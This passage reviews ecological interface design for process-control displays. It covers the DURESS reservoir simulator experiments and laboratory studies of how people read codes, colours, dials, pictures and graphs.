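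Most of the theory's promise lies in its principle for rules. Operators like to act on cues, but the usual cues are rules of thumb that can fail without warning. At Three Mile Island, the crew judged the amount of coolant from a water level that was normally a good guide but became unreliable once steam had formed in the system. A cue derived from the conservation of mass also holds in unfamiliar conditions, so an operator who merely reacts to it will often do what they would have chosen after careful reasoning.

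Some experiments support the preference for seeing over calculating. The psychologist Egon Brunswik had people judge sizes either by eye or by arithmetic. More of those who calculated got the exact answer, but their answers varied over ten times as much because some of them made extreme errors. Vicente and Rasmussen added that perception is not always better.

The phrase "direct perception" still overstates what happens when someone reads the balance graph. Vicente and Rasmussen conceded that directness is a matter of degree. Looking through a telescope is less direct than looking at something nearby, and reading a computer display is even less direct. People have to learn that a leaning line means a changing volume, so the graph depends partly on convention, as digits do. Vicente and Rasmussen meant their display for trained operators who would use it every day.

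A person who doubts what they see in the ordinary world can check it by walking round it or touching it. An operator cannot check a graph this way, because the designer has already decided which relations to extract. Gibson wrote that someone who looks at a picture has to trust "the original perceiver", and Vicente and Rasmussen changed this to "You have to trust the designer."

So anything the designer left out stays invisible. In the shoelace example, the tension in the lace would help a person discover that it had snapped, but none of the 15 meters measures tension. Experiments described in the 1992 paper suggest that people rarely compensate for such gaps. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues gave people diagrams of possible faults that omitted some categories. Both novices and technical experts tended to overlook the missing categories, and novices still did so, to a lesser degree, when told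 to consider faults that were not in the diagram. In a study of management decisions, people with an incomplete diagram did worse than people with none. In an experiment by Hollnagel, control engineers often treated the process as though it were built the way the display looked. A convincing picture of relations could therefore do harm if it omitted an important one.

Vicente and Rasmussen answered that laws such as the conservation of mass and energy hold during every fault, and that an operator can only use the means that the plant contains. This seems right, within limits. Any leak from the reservoir will upset the water balance, including one that nobody imagined. But the graph cannot show where the water is going, and it would not reveal chemical contamination that left the reservoir's volume and heat normal.

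Another difficulty is that Vicente and Rasmussen said people can rely on perception only in familiar situations, yet they built their method for unfamiliar ones. Presumably operators can still perceive an unfamiliar fault as a change in a familiar display. An operator who has watched the balance graph for a year knows how it looks when the amounts of water balance, and can notice when they no longer do without having seen that particular leak before. Working out the cause still takes reasoning. Vicente and Rasmussen wrote that if a display could not provide both easy perception and support for reasoning, it should provide support for reasoning.

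### Later criticism

The computer that draws the graph already has the numbers, so it could do the subtraction and turn on a leak light. Control engineers have long built systems that compare a plant with a mathematical model of it and diagnose faults from the difference. Vicente and Rasmussen preferred to leave diagnosis to the operator, partly because they wanted to help with faults that no programmer had listed. The two approaches can be combined. The *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for a particle-accelerator laboratory, recommends merging related readings into a single indication, such as "met" or "unmet" for a set of safety conditions, and requires that operators be able to open it and inspect the readings behind it. A leak light that opened into the balance graph would follow this advice.

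Vicente and Rasmussen also held that experiments should test only the form of a display, because analysis can settle its content. Analysis can establish that operators need a flow reading to check a balance, but not that they will use it or notice it among forty others.

It is also hard to say what an experiment on ecological interface design tests. One of the approach's developers wrote in *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* (2018) that the name refers to a process of exploring a field of work, not to a particular kind of picture. McIlroy and Stanton (2015), in *Ecological interface design two decades on*, reviewed its applications since 1992 and found that 40% did not cite Rasmussen's skills, rules and knowledge scheme, although the approach's three principles derive from it. A good result with one of these displays may therefore be weak evidence for the original theory, and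 a bad one may only mean that the designer applied the method poorly.

In *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (2014), Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek, who had designed such displays themselves, reported usability concerns and misconceptions from their own and other people's projects. They proposed moving past the label "ecological", which they expected to become redundant as engineers came to judge any display by whether it helps people think productively about a problem.

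Some researchers also worried that a display showing the exact physical limit may encourage people to work close to it. In aviation, a pilot who can see the lowest path that clears a mountain might fly it. *Risk Perception in Ecological Information Systems* attributes this risk to the analysis behind most ecological displays, which covers physical causes and neglects rules, procedures and regulations. Comans, Borst and colleagues (2013) tested 16 professional pilots in a terrain-avoidance task and found that they kept farther from the ground when the display also showed a limit based on a rule. This answers the objection for that task, but it extends the method beyond physical laws. A legal minimum height is a convention, and a designer has to update the display whenever the regulator changes it.

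A related concern in air traffic control is that a display of all the routes that avoid a conflict between aircraft shows a route that barely avoids one the same way as a route with plenty of room, though a little wind could cause a conflict on the narrower route. In *Ecological interface design*, Klomp, Borst and Mulder (2014) developed a measure of how well a route withstands such disturbances, which they thought might help controllers choose safer routes. The quantities in a reservoir are also hard to know for certain, but the DURESS graphs draw each one as an exact line.

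In *Ecological Interface Design* (2019), Bennett and Flach reviewed the experiments and found that the method had been very successful where physical laws govern the work, as in process control. Designers had largely ignored work that depends on people's intentions, such as searching for information, and had made few displays for senses other than sight. The method's success in process control makes sense because conservation laws give the designer something definite to draw. Vicente and Rasmussen wrote in 1992 that only tests in other fields could establish how far the method generalises.

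Recent theoretical work has moved into these other fields. *Examining the Interface Design of Tidyverse* (2025) applies the approach to a set of data analysis tools for the programming language R. It contrasts ecological design with user-centred design, which assumes that users know best what works for them, and points out that users may not understand a complex system well enough to know. Wong and Obolonkova (2025) propose a framework for placing explanations of an AI model's outputs within an ecological display. In these cases the designer has no equivalent of the mass balance. An explanation of a model's output is itself an estimate, and the user cannot check it against a conserved quantity.

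The psychological idea that gave the method its name also remains unsettled. *The Case for Design Affordances* (Koutamanis, 2026) describes the design literature on affordances as a disparate body of knowledge and opinion. *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality* (2025) bases a new definition on the idea that people choose as well as their limited information and mental capacity allow. This debate does not affect the balance graph, because the slope of its line shows the difference between inflow and outflow whether an operator sees the leak at once or has to work it out.

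## Laboratory tests of codes, pictures and graphs

The simplest way to test a claim about the form of a display is to give people the same information in different forms and measure how quickly and accurately they use it. In a typical laboratory test, an experimenter shows someone a sign, a drawing or a graph, often for less than a second, and asks one question about it. The person isn't running a plant and usually isn't looking for a fault. Many of the early tests were for radar screens and aircraft cockpits, where people had to take readings at a glance.

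### How many signs people can tell apart

If a code alphabet has N equally likely signs, each sign carries log₂ N bits of information, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. A light with three colours carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A three-digit number can take 1,000 values and carries up to about 10 bits.

Real signs seldom reach these maximums, because some appear far more often than others. If a light is green 99% of the time and red 1% of the time, it carries on average

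0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) + 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 0.08 bits.

A red signal from this light carries 6.6 bits because it is so unexpected. Bits measure how much a signal reduces a person's uncertainty, regardless of its importance, so a warning about a blown bulb can carry as many bits as an equally rare warning about a leaking reactor.

George Miller's 1956 paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* compared experiments in which people had to identify one stimulus at a time, such as the pitch of a tone or the size of a square. They made few mistakes with four possible values, but mistakes became common as the experimenters added more. The information people took in levelled off at about 2.6 bits on average, equivalent to identifying six or seven values perfectly. People can distinguish far more tones or shades when they compare two directly, but an operator who glances at a single coloured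 light has nothing to compare it with.

*Radar Symbology* (Honigfeld, 1964) collected similar limits for the signs that designers might use on a radar screen. The US Army was considering a standard set because each contractor had been free to invent its own, so the same thing might appear as a number on one radar and as a letter or a shape on another. The limits below apply to good viewing conditions, and the last column converts them into bits.

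| Property of the sign | Values people can identify | Bits per sign |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of a line | 24, after two or three hours of training | 4.6 |
| Shape of an ellipse, from a flat line to a full circle | 8 | 3.0 |
| Hue | 5 to 8 | 2.3 to 3.0 |
| Length of a line | 4 | 2.0 |
| Diameter of a disc | 3 to 5 | 1.6 to 2.3 |
| Flash rate | 3 | 1.6 |
| Brightness | 2 or 3 | 1.0 to 1.6 |

People reach these limits abruptly. They identified four line lengths between a tenth of an inch and one inch without error. With five lengths, they got about one line in ten wrong, and beyond five, errors rose rapidly.

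The angle of a line is the exception in the table. Each sign in an angle alphabet is a short line pointing outwards from a centre, like the hand of a clock. In the 24-sign version, the signs next to the vertical and the horizontal are only 10 degrees away from them, while the others are 17 or 18 degrees apart. People identify vertical and horizontal lines fastest and most accurately, so they probably use them as reference points for judging the rest. Even so, Honigfeld recommended the 24 signs only where an error rate of about 2% was acceptable, and alphabets of 20, 16 or 12 for screens with interference. People do much worse without a fixed alphabet. When untrained observers estimated the direction of a line freely, half of their estimates were wrong by more than 6 degrees and one in twenty by more than 15. The pointers on a traditional control panel are also lines at an angle, which may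 partly explain why Rasmussen and Goodstein's operators could judge them without reading the numbers.

After recognising a sign, a person must also work out what it means. Honigfeld describes a 1956 experiment by Learner and Alluisi that measured this decoding step. They gave four groups of 20 people signs made of lines around a centre, which stood for altitudes from 1,000 to 50,000 feet, and each group used a different decoding rule. In the binary code, each line position had a value that was a power of two, so lines worth 2, 16 and 32 meant 50,000 feet. The decimal code used similar signs but gave the positions other values, so lines worth 2 and 5 meant 7,000 feet. A clock code showed the tens on one hand and the units on the other. A "wheel" code required calculations such as (7 − 1) × 8 + 2 = 50.

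People decoded the decimal and clock signs faster than the binary and wheel signs, and made the most mistakes with the wheel. The binary and decimal signs were about equally easy to see, so the difference in speed between them came from the arithmetic. This supports the weaker version of Vekker's argument, that the reader of a code still has to decode it.

### Numerals, colours and shapes

Designers are rarely limited to one physical property, and several experimenters compared different kinds of signs. Honigfeld reports that Hitt tested numerals, letters, geometric shapes, colours and configurations in 1961. Numerals and colours did best. Hitt also found that searching for a sign and recognising it were independent parts of the task. Numerals did better than colours where correct recognition mattered more than a quick search.

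In 1958 Anderson and Fitts compared three sets of signs: nine colours, nine numerals, and the nine numerals in black on the nine coloured backgrounds. They flashed rows of signs for a tenth of a second to 12 people, who then wrote down what they had seen. Each colour or numeral carried 3.17 bits because it was one of nine, so a row of six contained 19 bits. A row of three numerals on coloured backgrounds also contained 19 bits, because each combined sign was one of 81.

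| Row of signs | Bits in the row | Bits people reported correctly | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six colours | 19.0 | 7.7 | 40% |
| Six numerals | 19.0 | 14.3 | 75% |
| Three numerals on coloured backgrounds | 19.0 | 17.0 | 89% |

People took in the most information when it was presented in fewer signs with two properties each. Schooling probably explains much of the advantage of numerals over colours, because the participants had read numerals since childhood but had never read messages in colours such as flesh, indigo and pink.

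Colour is much better than shape for finding things. In a 1964 experiment by Smith and Thomas, eight people counted the objects of a given colour or shape on screens with 20, 60 or 100 items. They counted faster and more accurately by colour than by shape, with all three sets of shapes tested. But colour helps only people who know which colour to look for. In 1962, Smith showed 12 people 300 crowded displays and timed how long they took to find a target. They were much faster on multicoloured displays when they knew the target's colour in advance. When they did not know it, they took as long as on single-colour displays.

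An operator scanning a page for red will therefore find a red value quickly, but this would not help with the leaking tank, where every value is green.

Adding more properties to a sign does not always improve it. Newman and Davis trained ten Navy men thoroughly on symbols that varied in shape, colour, brightness and flash rate. Shape combined with colour gave the best results. The three flash rates caused confusion, and the experimenters advised against using them as a code in any task. Honigfeld wrote that a large display of blinking lights "might be nothing short of maddening" and agreed that flashing is useful only for attracting attention.

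Operators also have to learn what these signs mean, and a short test does not show how much effort that takes. Bergum and Burrell taught people a second set of radar symbols and then tested them under stress. Learning new meanings for old symbols caused significant confusion, while learning new symbols caused less trouble. An operator who moves to another plant, or whose plant replaces its control system, may face the same problem.

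### Reading an exact value

An altimeter has to cover tens of thousands of feet and also show small changes in height. A single pointer on a dial of normal size cannot do both, so the standard altimeter of the 1940s had three pointers on one face, for hundreds, thousands and tens of thousands of feet. In one collection of anonymous reports about misread instruments, misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet was the most common mistake, at 13% of the incidents.

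Grether (1948), in *Design of Instrument Dials for Ease of Reading*, argued that larger or brighter dials would not prevent most serious errors, because pilots made them when working out what the instrument meant, after they had seen it. He expected most altimeter errors to disappear if the instrument had one pointer and a counter showing how many times the pointer had gone round. His *Instrument Reading* (1981), a reprint of a 1949 paper, surveyed the devices that engineers had used to fit a long scale into a small instrument. Most were very hard to read, except the direct-reading counter, which shows the number in digits. Even an ordinary clock, which also has several hands, caused difficulty. With the best clock designs, Air Force pilots took about five seconds to read and write down the time, and about 7% of their readings were wrong.

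Digits have an advantage here because they appear in a fixed place and the reader does not have to combine the positions of several hands. American experimenters of the same period showed 60 people various scales for 0.12 seconds, too short for an eye movement. People misread a scale that slid behind a small window 0.5% of the time, a round dial 10.9% of the time, and a long vertical scale 35.5% of the time. People read the window scale most accurately largely because they knew exactly where to look, whereas the pointer on a long scale could be anywhere along it. The differences would probably have been smaller if people had had more time to look.

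A pilot also uses an altimeter to see how fast the aircraft is climbing and when to level off. *The Presentation of Height Information in Aircraft* (1961) concludes that no single format suits every use. It recommends a digital counter, which shows the height unambiguously, and a pointer that turns once every 1,000 feet, which shows how quickly the height is changing. Rolling digits are hard to read in a fast descent, but a pilot can see that the pointer is spinning without reading a number.

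Pilots may not use displays that combine a pointer with numbers as the designers intended. Spady's *How a pilot looks at altitude* reanalysed recordings of the eye movements of commercial pilots whose altimeters had a pointer and a small window containing a numbered drum. The pilots seldom looked at the window, and their average look lasted 0.6 seconds, which suggested to Spady that the window was hard to read. Pilots usually know roughly how high they are, so they may also have felt little need to check. This is dangerous because a pilot who is wrong by 1,000 feet may not check either.

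### Pictures against words

Weapons displays for fighter aircraft offered a good test of drawings, because a bomb under a wing has a real shape and position that a drawing can copy. In *Information Processing Load of Graphic Versus Alphanumeric Weapon Format Displays*, Stollings (1982) projected slides on a small screen for 24 fighter pilots seated in a mock-up of an F-16 cockpit. Each slide showed a load of bombs as a list of words and numbers, a black-and-white drawing of the aircraft with its bombs in place, or a colour version of the drawing. In the colour version, the bombs were yellow, armed bombs had a green middle, and the fuel tank under the fuselage turned red when the master switch was on.

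Even the drawings were partly symbolic. They showed the distance between falling bombs in words and numbers. One arrow meant that the aircraft would release bombs singly, and two arrows meant in pairs, regardless of which bombs the arrows pointed at.

When the pilots could look for as long as they liked, the format made no difference. They took about 0.8 seconds to answer questions that needed one piece of information and about 1.3 seconds for those that needed two. They got 4% of the simple questions and 5% of the complex ones wrong in every format.

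Stollings then controlled the exposure with a shutter, using times from 63 to 750 milliseconds, and asked the question beforehand. On simple questions the formats again gave similar results. On complex questions the pilots did better with the coloured drawing at the three shorter exposures, but by 750 milliseconds the advantage had disappeared. In a last test, the question came before the slide on half of the trials and after it on the other half, in random order. These are the percentages of correct answers:

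| Format | 63 ms, question before | 63 ms, question after | 252 ms, question before | 252 ms, question after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and numbers | 68 | 43 | 94 | 67 |
| Black-and-white drawing | 70 | 48 | 90 | 73 |
| Coloured drawing | 88 | 70 | 97 | 87 |

Stollings concluded that pictures are better than text at short exposures, but the results support this only for the coloured picture. The black-and-white drawing was hardly better than the list, and at 111 milliseconds with the question asked first it was worse, with 64% correct against 78%. Stollings did not test a coloured list, so the advantage may have come from colour alone or from colour combined with a drawing.

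The exposures were also shorter than a pilot's normal look at a screen. Stollings cites an estimate that the pilot of a single-seat aircraft has one to five seconds to look at a display. By that estimate, a pilot would usually have time to read any of the three formats, although one who had to look away almost at once would do better with the coloured drawing. In the last test, the format mattered even for simple questions asked in advance, although it had not mattered for such questions before. Stollings thought this was because the pilots no longer knew whether a question would come first, so they could not settle on a fixed place to look. This makes the last test more relevant to supervisors, who often don't know where to look either.

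Ramakrishnan (1999), in *Study of symbols coding in airway facilities*, made a similar comparison with people who maintain the equipment behind air traffic control. The 28 specialists and managers learned symbols for the facilities and services of the US Federal Aviation Administration, then recalled and recognised them. Some symbols were pictures, some were letters and numbers, and some combined the two. The participants responded slowest to the letters and numbers, but found the pictures hardest to learn. The combined symbols did best overall and got the highest ratings. People who already knew some of the facilities were no faster or more accurate than the others.

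A separate experiment on words and drawings helps to explain this split in the results. Stollings reports that in 1975 Potter and Faulconer showed people 96 objects, either as line drawings or as written names. People needed almost the same exposure to recognise half of them, 44 milliseconds for drawings and 46 for words. They took 260 milliseconds longer to name a drawing aloud than to read out a word, but were 51 milliseconds faster with drawings when they had to say whether the object belonged to a category, such as food. Potter and Faulconer proposed that a drawing leads quickly to the idea of the object and only then to its name, whereas a reader can pronounce a word before thinking about what it means. By this account, a label is better for an operator who has to report a pump's identity over the telephone, while a drawing may be better for one who has to decide what kind of equipment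 has failed.

### Arrangement and graphs

Position can also carry meaning, apparently more efficiently than colour. Honigfeld reports an experiment in which people named a number or pressed a key for each signal. They did far better when ten lights in different places represented the numbers than when ten colours did. The arrangement of ordinary dials also makes a large difference. American researchers in the 1940s lined up 16 instruments so that every pointer was at nine o'clock when all was well. A deviating pointer was easy to see because it broke the line, and people could check the whole panel and press a switch in about three-quarters of a second. They took about 1.6 seconds when the researchers broke the pattern into groups of four.

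In 1969 Ochanine, who had developed the idea of the operative image, published a test of three layouts of signal lamps. Twenty people made 13 errors with one layout, 52 with another and 169 with the third. The article's counts of the lamps are inconsistent, so it is hard to convert these totals into error rates. Ochanine also compared two diagrams of a power station's oil circuit, and the redrawn one cut the average time for an operation by a factor of more than 3.5. This effect is much larger than most laboratory differences between codes. But he had selected and rearranged the diagram's contents around what the operators had to do, so the result concerns the choice of information as much as its form.

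A graph can be designed so that its shape shows whether a process is normal. Suppose a plant has two inputs, and its output should equal their average. A designer could show the three values as bars, with the output between the inputs, or as the corners of a triangle. If the inputs are 40 and 60, the output should be 50, and the tops of the bars then form a straight line. If the output falls to 42, the line sags in the middle. Other normal values, such as 20, 30 and 40, also form a straight line. But the triangle takes many shapes and sizes in normal operation, so an observer has to learn which ones are normal.

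In a 1989 paper called *Object Displays Do Not Always Support Better Integrated Task Performance*, Sanderson and colleagues found that, for a task of this type, people detected faults better with bars whose tops lined up than with a triangle. Some psychologists had argued that people combine values more easily when a single object represents them, which would favour the triangle. The shape helped when it matched the rule that the process obeyed, whether or not the values belonged to one object.

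Bennett and Flach came to the same conclusion in a 1992 review of the experiments. Psychologists had also assumed that a graph that shows the combined picture clearly must make the individual values harder to read. Bennett and Flach thought designers could largely avoid this problem by adding scales, labels and digits. The altimeter specialists had reached much the same solution for a single quantity.

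These experiments are the closest laboratory counterpart to the tank graph. They support the claim that a relation is easier to see when the display shows it as one visible feature, but only if the designer picked the right relation. Like the tank example, they favour the graph, because the experimenters usually define a fault as a break in the relation that the best graph displays.

### Realistic pictures

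*Bridging the Gap Between the Human Operator and the Far Away Technical System* (Wittenberg, 2001) proposed lifelike pictures of equipment for plants that operators control from a distance. In a conventional diagram, a pump is a circle with a few lines in it, as a German industrial standard prescribes. Wittenberg, who worked at Siemens, replaced this symbol with a three-dimensional drawing that looked like a pump, and redrew the other equipment in the same way. A tank showed its level as liquid in a vessel. When the level was wrong, a line marked the target and arrows pointed in the direction it had to move. Coloured columns showed how far the plant was from each of its production goals.

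Wittenberg compared this display with conventional diagrams in two experiments. In one, German graduate students kept a simulated distillation column running through various malfunctions and filled in questionnaires about the malfunctions and their impressions. Their answers favoured the new display. In the other, Japanese graduate students ran a simulated heating system for a block of flats with each display in turn. With the new display, they responded faster to malfunctions, missed fewer of them, and kept the temperature closer to its target.

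It is hard to attribute these results to realism, because the new display also added target lines, arrows and coloured columns that showed what was wrong and which way to correct it. An outlined tank with the same additions might have worked just as well. Wittenberg reports that the differences were statistically significant but gives neither their size nor the number of students.

Other evidence suggests that realism often hinders performance. In Smith and Thomas's counting experiment, one set of shapes showed five real aircraft types, including the C-54 and the B-52. People counted these more slowly than circles and triangles, and more accurate outlines would not have helped if the aircraft themselves look alike. Simple military symbols for a ship, a missile or a gun, which are also pictures, gave the fastest counts, probably because each symbol differed clearly from the others.

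People's preferences are a poor guide to how well a display works. In *Naive Realism* (2005), Smallman and St. John argued that people trust realistic displays too much because they overestimate how much they take in when they look at a scene. Such displays can look convincing while hiding the distances and differences that a person needs to judge. Older research on colour also found that preference did not match performance. Stollings describes a 1981 experiment by Calhoun and Herron in which pilots identified engine failures in a cockpit simulator. They responded faster with electronic screens than with traditional instruments, and equally fast whether the screen was in colour or not, yet 82% chose colour as the best format. Tullis found that colour in graphs did not help people diagnose faults, though they also clearly preferred it.

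### From a flashed slide to a control room

No single format was best across these experiments. In 1975 Christ reviewed 42 studies of colour and found that its effect depended heavily on the task, and the same is true of the other formats. Digits are best for reading an exact value, colour for finding a known target, aligned pointers for checking many readings at once, and a well-matched graph for judging a relation. A supervisor does all of these things within a few minutes, which is a reason to show the same data in several formats and helps explain why combined displays often did well in the tests.

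Differences measured over fractions of a second may vanish when people have longer to look. In Stollings's experiment, they vanished when people had three-quarters of a second. An operator watching the level in a tank fall slowly has minutes, so saving 50 milliseconds per reading is of little direct use. Speed might still matter indirectly, because an operator who has to read hundreds of values will skip some of them, and people can check a panel often if each check takes less than a second.

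Practice can also remove the difference between codes. Christ followed the review with a research programme, published in 1977, in which thoroughly practised people identified signs, then did three or four tasks at once at a console, and finally acted as air traffic controllers. Once they were proficient at controlling traffic, they performed equally well with colour and shape codes. Most of the short experiments used novices, whereas professional operators use the same screens for years. Christ's result fits what Rasmussen and Goodstein expected of familiar work, but it does not show what happens in a rare fault.

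A more basic difference is that the experimenter supplies the question. A pilot in the mock-up knew that someone was about to ask how many bombs were armed, but an operator has to decide without prompting to compare the tank's flows, perhaps in the second hour of a quiet shift. Honigfeld notes that people become less alert to rare targets mainly during the second half-hour of a watch. Most of these experiments did not last that long.

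Limits found in the laboratory apply to the control room more reliably than advantages found there. If trained people in a quiet room confuse five flash rates or five line lengths, a tired crew with several alarms sounding will not do better, so a designer can rule out that set of codes without building a simulator. But a graph that works best when people know which relation to watch may lose that advantage when they don't. To find out, researchers need a process that changes over time, responds to controls and develops faults without warning.

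## Experiments with a small simulated plant

DURESS is a simulated plant with two reservoirs, for which Vicente and Rasmussen designed their balance graphs. It runs on one computer, so researchers could give the same faults to many people, and later versions logged every control movement. In *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, Vicente (1991) found no earlier experiment that compared a display built on the abstraction hierarchy with any other kind. The doctoral experiment that followed used two displays, which most later work on DURESS also used.

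### The component drawing and the balance display

The **component drawing**, which the experimenters called P for "physical", is a mimic diagram. It shows 16 values: the settings of six valves, two pumps and two heaters, and the volume, temperature and water demand of each reservoir. The **balance display**, called P+F for "physical and functional", includes the same drawing and adds 18 values, including the flow through each pipe and the heat entering and leaving each reservoir. It shows many of these values in the water and energy graphs described earlier.

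The added values make some faults much easier to tell apart. Suppose an operator sets two valves to admit 4 and 3 litres per second to a reservoir while 5 flow out, so the volume should rise by 2 litres per second. If the first valve blocks, inflow drops to 3 and the volume falls by 2 litres per second. A leak of 4 litres per second would cause the same fall. The component drawing still shows the valves at 4 and 3 in both cases. The temperature would eventually distinguish the faults, because a blocked valve also keeps cold water out, but the operator would have to work that out. With the flow bars on the balance display, the operator can tell the faults apart at once, because a leak leaves all the inflow bars unchanged.

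An operator with the balance display would therefore have an advantage here even if the display showed the flows as plain digits. This complicates every comparison between the two displays, because they differ in information as well as form.

### Diagnosis after half a minute

Vicente (1992), in *Memory recall in a process control system*, reported the results of the doctoral experiment, which tested 24 graduate students. Twelve were "theoretical experts", students of mechanical or nuclear engineering who knew the physics but had never run the plant. The other 12, the novices, had never majored in science or engineering. On a 20-question test about heat and flow, the experts averaged 14.7 correct answers and the novices 9.6. Vicente did not want experienced operators, because they might recognise a well-practised incident without understanding the plant.

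In each trial, a participant watched DURESS for 25 to 30 seconds without touching the controls. The screen then went blank, and the participant estimated the final value of all 34 variables, including the 18 that the component drawing did not show. Next, the participant answered questions about what had happened. In half of the trials, the plant obeyed the laws of physics. Either nothing changed, a reservoir's volume changed because supply and demand differed, or one of three faults occurred: a leak, a blocked valve or a change in the temperature of the feedwater. In the other half, Vicente shuffled the recorded variables among trials, so the values on the screen did not belong together. Nobody told the participants which faults to expect or whether their answers were right.

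Vicente scored the diagnoses at three levels of detail: whether participants could tell shuffled trials from lawful ones, whether they could tell shuffled, normal and faulty trials apart, and whether they could identify the exact event. Scores were higher with the balance display at all three levels (p < 0.001 for each). The table shows how many people in each group did better with each display.

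| Group | What they had to identify | Better with balance display | Equal | Better with component drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Shuffled or lawful | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Experts | Shuffled, normal or faulty | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Experts | Exact event | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Novices | Shuffled or lawful | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Novices | Shuffled, normal or faulty | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Novices | Exact event | 7 | 1 | 4 |

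The experts clearly gained from the balance display, while the novices' results were mixed. Vicente's statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether the experts gained more. An analysis of the average scores showed no such difference, but a test based on the counts in the table showed one at the two finer levels. Vicente gave more weight to the counts because the wide variation in the novices' scores could have hidden a difference in the averages. Each person saw only three faults with each display in the scored sessions, so the evidence is limited, but it suggests that a graph of a conservation law is most useful to someone who already knows the law.

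People recalled the 16 basic values better after using the component drawing than after using the balance display, probably because the drawing gave them less to look at. Everyone used both displays, and recall was better with whichever one came second. People who moved from the balance display to the drawing recalled the basic values much better after the switch. Vicente suggested that they had got used to a denser screen, though ordinary practice may account for part of the improvement.

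People who recalled the added values more accurately tended to diagnose better. The correlation between recall error for these values and diagnosis score was −0.41 at the coarsest level of scoring and −0.36 at the finest. For the basic values it was between −0.20 and −0.26. Vicente took this as evidence that flows and balances are what matter for diagnosis. That is plausible, but with 24 people it is hard to tell correlations of these sizes apart.

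Vicente checked whether the values that each person recalled agreed with each other, using equations such as the rule that a reservoir's inflow equals the sum of its two supplies. After a shuffled trial, people who had used the balance display recalled values that contradicted one another, as the values on the screen had. People who had used the component drawing recalled values that agreed with each other about equally well after lawful and shuffled trials, so what they recalled from the shuffled trials was more consistent than what the screen had shown.

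The test itself partly produced this result, because someone who has to estimate 18 values that never appeared on the screen will probably calculate them from the rules, and calculated values tend to agree. But an operator who sees an open valve and assumes water is flowing through it is reasoning in much the same way, and during a fault that assumption may be wrong.

### Months at the controls

In DURESS II, a later version, participants controlled the process themselves instead of watching it for half a minute. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports a six-month study in which each participant used one of the two displays to start up, tune and shut down the plant, and to deal with routine and non-routine faults. Those with the balance display detected faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately and compensated for them sooner. There were also substantial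 differences between individuals.

Studies by Pawlak and Vicente (1996), Reising and Sanderson (2000), and Ham and Yoon (2001) also introduced faults into interactive simulations, and their results favoured ecological displays. In *Designing for Adaptation to Novelty and Change*, Hajdukiewicz and Vicente nevertheless thought such studies were weak evidence that the display helps people adapt to the unexpected, partly because participants in an interactive simulation do not all face the same problem. If a pump fails, someone relying on it is in trouble, while someone using only the other pump may not notice. Christoffersen and colleagues had made the same point about their own data from the long study.

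Another reason is that a display may be better all the time. People who do better with the balance display during a fault may also have done better before it, and the fault may have hurt their performance as much as everyone else's. To show that a display helps operators handle novel situations, an experimenter has to measure how much each group's performance drops when something changes. Diagnosis accuracy can't measure that drop, because in normal operation there is nothing to diagnose.

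Researchers have disagreed about whether the balance display helps in normal operation. Earlier reports had found no difference between the displays when nothing was wrong. In *Revisiting three ecological interface design experiments to investigate performance and control stability*, Carrasco, Jamieson and St-Cyr (2014) reanalyzed archived data from the period when participants were still learning. In two of the experiments, the groups had been matched for cognitive style, a measure of how people prefer to learn. The groups with the ecological display reached their targets significantly faster and kept the plant steadier. Adding a third experiment, which differed in whether participants met early faults and noisy sensors, did not change the conclusion. The earlier reports may have found no difference because their comparisons did not control for differences between people, which can easily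 hide the effect of a display when groups are small.

### A plant that responds differently

Hajdukiewicz and Vicente designed an experiment that avoided the problems with faults. They recruited 16 engineering students, assigned eight to each display, and matched the groups for cognitive style. Each student ran DURESS II for about 25 hours, across 80 start-ups. A start-up was complete when both reservoirs had met their temperature and outflow targets for five consecutive minutes.

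For the last 20 start-ups, the experimenters changed how quickly the equipment responded. Normally the heaters had a time constant of 15 seconds, meaning that they completed about 63% of any change in that time, and the pumps and valves had a time constant of 5 seconds. The experimenters multiplied all of these by the same factor, which varied unpredictably from trial to trial between 0.1 and 10, so the heaters' time constant could be anywhere from 1.5 to 150 seconds. Every participant met the same changes, regardless of what they were doing at the time. The table shows the average change from matching start-ups in the previous 20.

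| Measure | Component drawing | Balance display |
|---|---|---|
| Time to complete the start-up | +43% | +24% |
| Time to reach all the targets for the first time | +99% | +93% |
| Time spent swinging around the targets before settling | +112% | +58% |
| Largest deviation beyond the targets | +51% | −26% |

The choice of display made little difference to how soon people first reached the targets, but the balance graph helped them bring the plant to rest afterwards. A reservoir can be at the right volume while more water is entering than leaving, and the line on the graph shows this before the level has moved noticeably. With slow equipment, an operator who waits for the level to drift will correct it too late and then overcorrect. Before the change, people who used the component drawing overshot their targets by less, but this advantage disappeared after the change.

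The experimenters also wanted to know whether participants in each group memorised a sequence of settings or used whatever settings kept the balances right at the time. They asked each participant to write instructions for somebody who had never seen DURESS. After the last 20 start-ups, all eight people with the balance display described adjusting their actions to the speed of the equipment. Only three or four of the eight with the component drawing did so, depending on which of the paper's two counts one uses. The groups' recorded control movements differed in the same direction, but the differences were not statistically significant.

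Two of the people with the component drawing did about as well as the others. They had found a rule that gave the right heater settings without a graph. The first heater's setting should equal the demand for water from the first reservoir, and the second heater's should equal one third of the demand from the second. The one third follows from the energy balance if feedwater arrives at 10 °C, because each litre must then be warmed by 30 degrees to hold the first reservoir at 40 °C and by 10 degrees to hold the second at 20 °C.

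Changing the speed of the equipment does not alter these final settings, so the rule kept working throughout the experiment. It would fail if the feedwater temperature changed. If the water arrived at 5 °C, someone following the rule would still warm it by 30 and 10 degrees, and the reservoirs would settle at 35 °C and 15 °C. Vicente's earlier experiment included that kind of fault, but this one did not. The two successful participants show that a good rule can make up for a missing graph, though perhaps only while the conditions behind the rule hold.

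### Form or information

Neither Vicente's experiment nor the one with altered equipment speeds can show whether the balance display works because of its graphs or its 18 extra values. In their 1992 account of the doctoral results, Vicente and Rasmussen pointed out that the balance display looks the same in lawful and shuffled trials, yet people remembered the values worse in shuffled trials. They concluded that visual form could not explain the memory advantage, and that the added information must be at least part of the cause.

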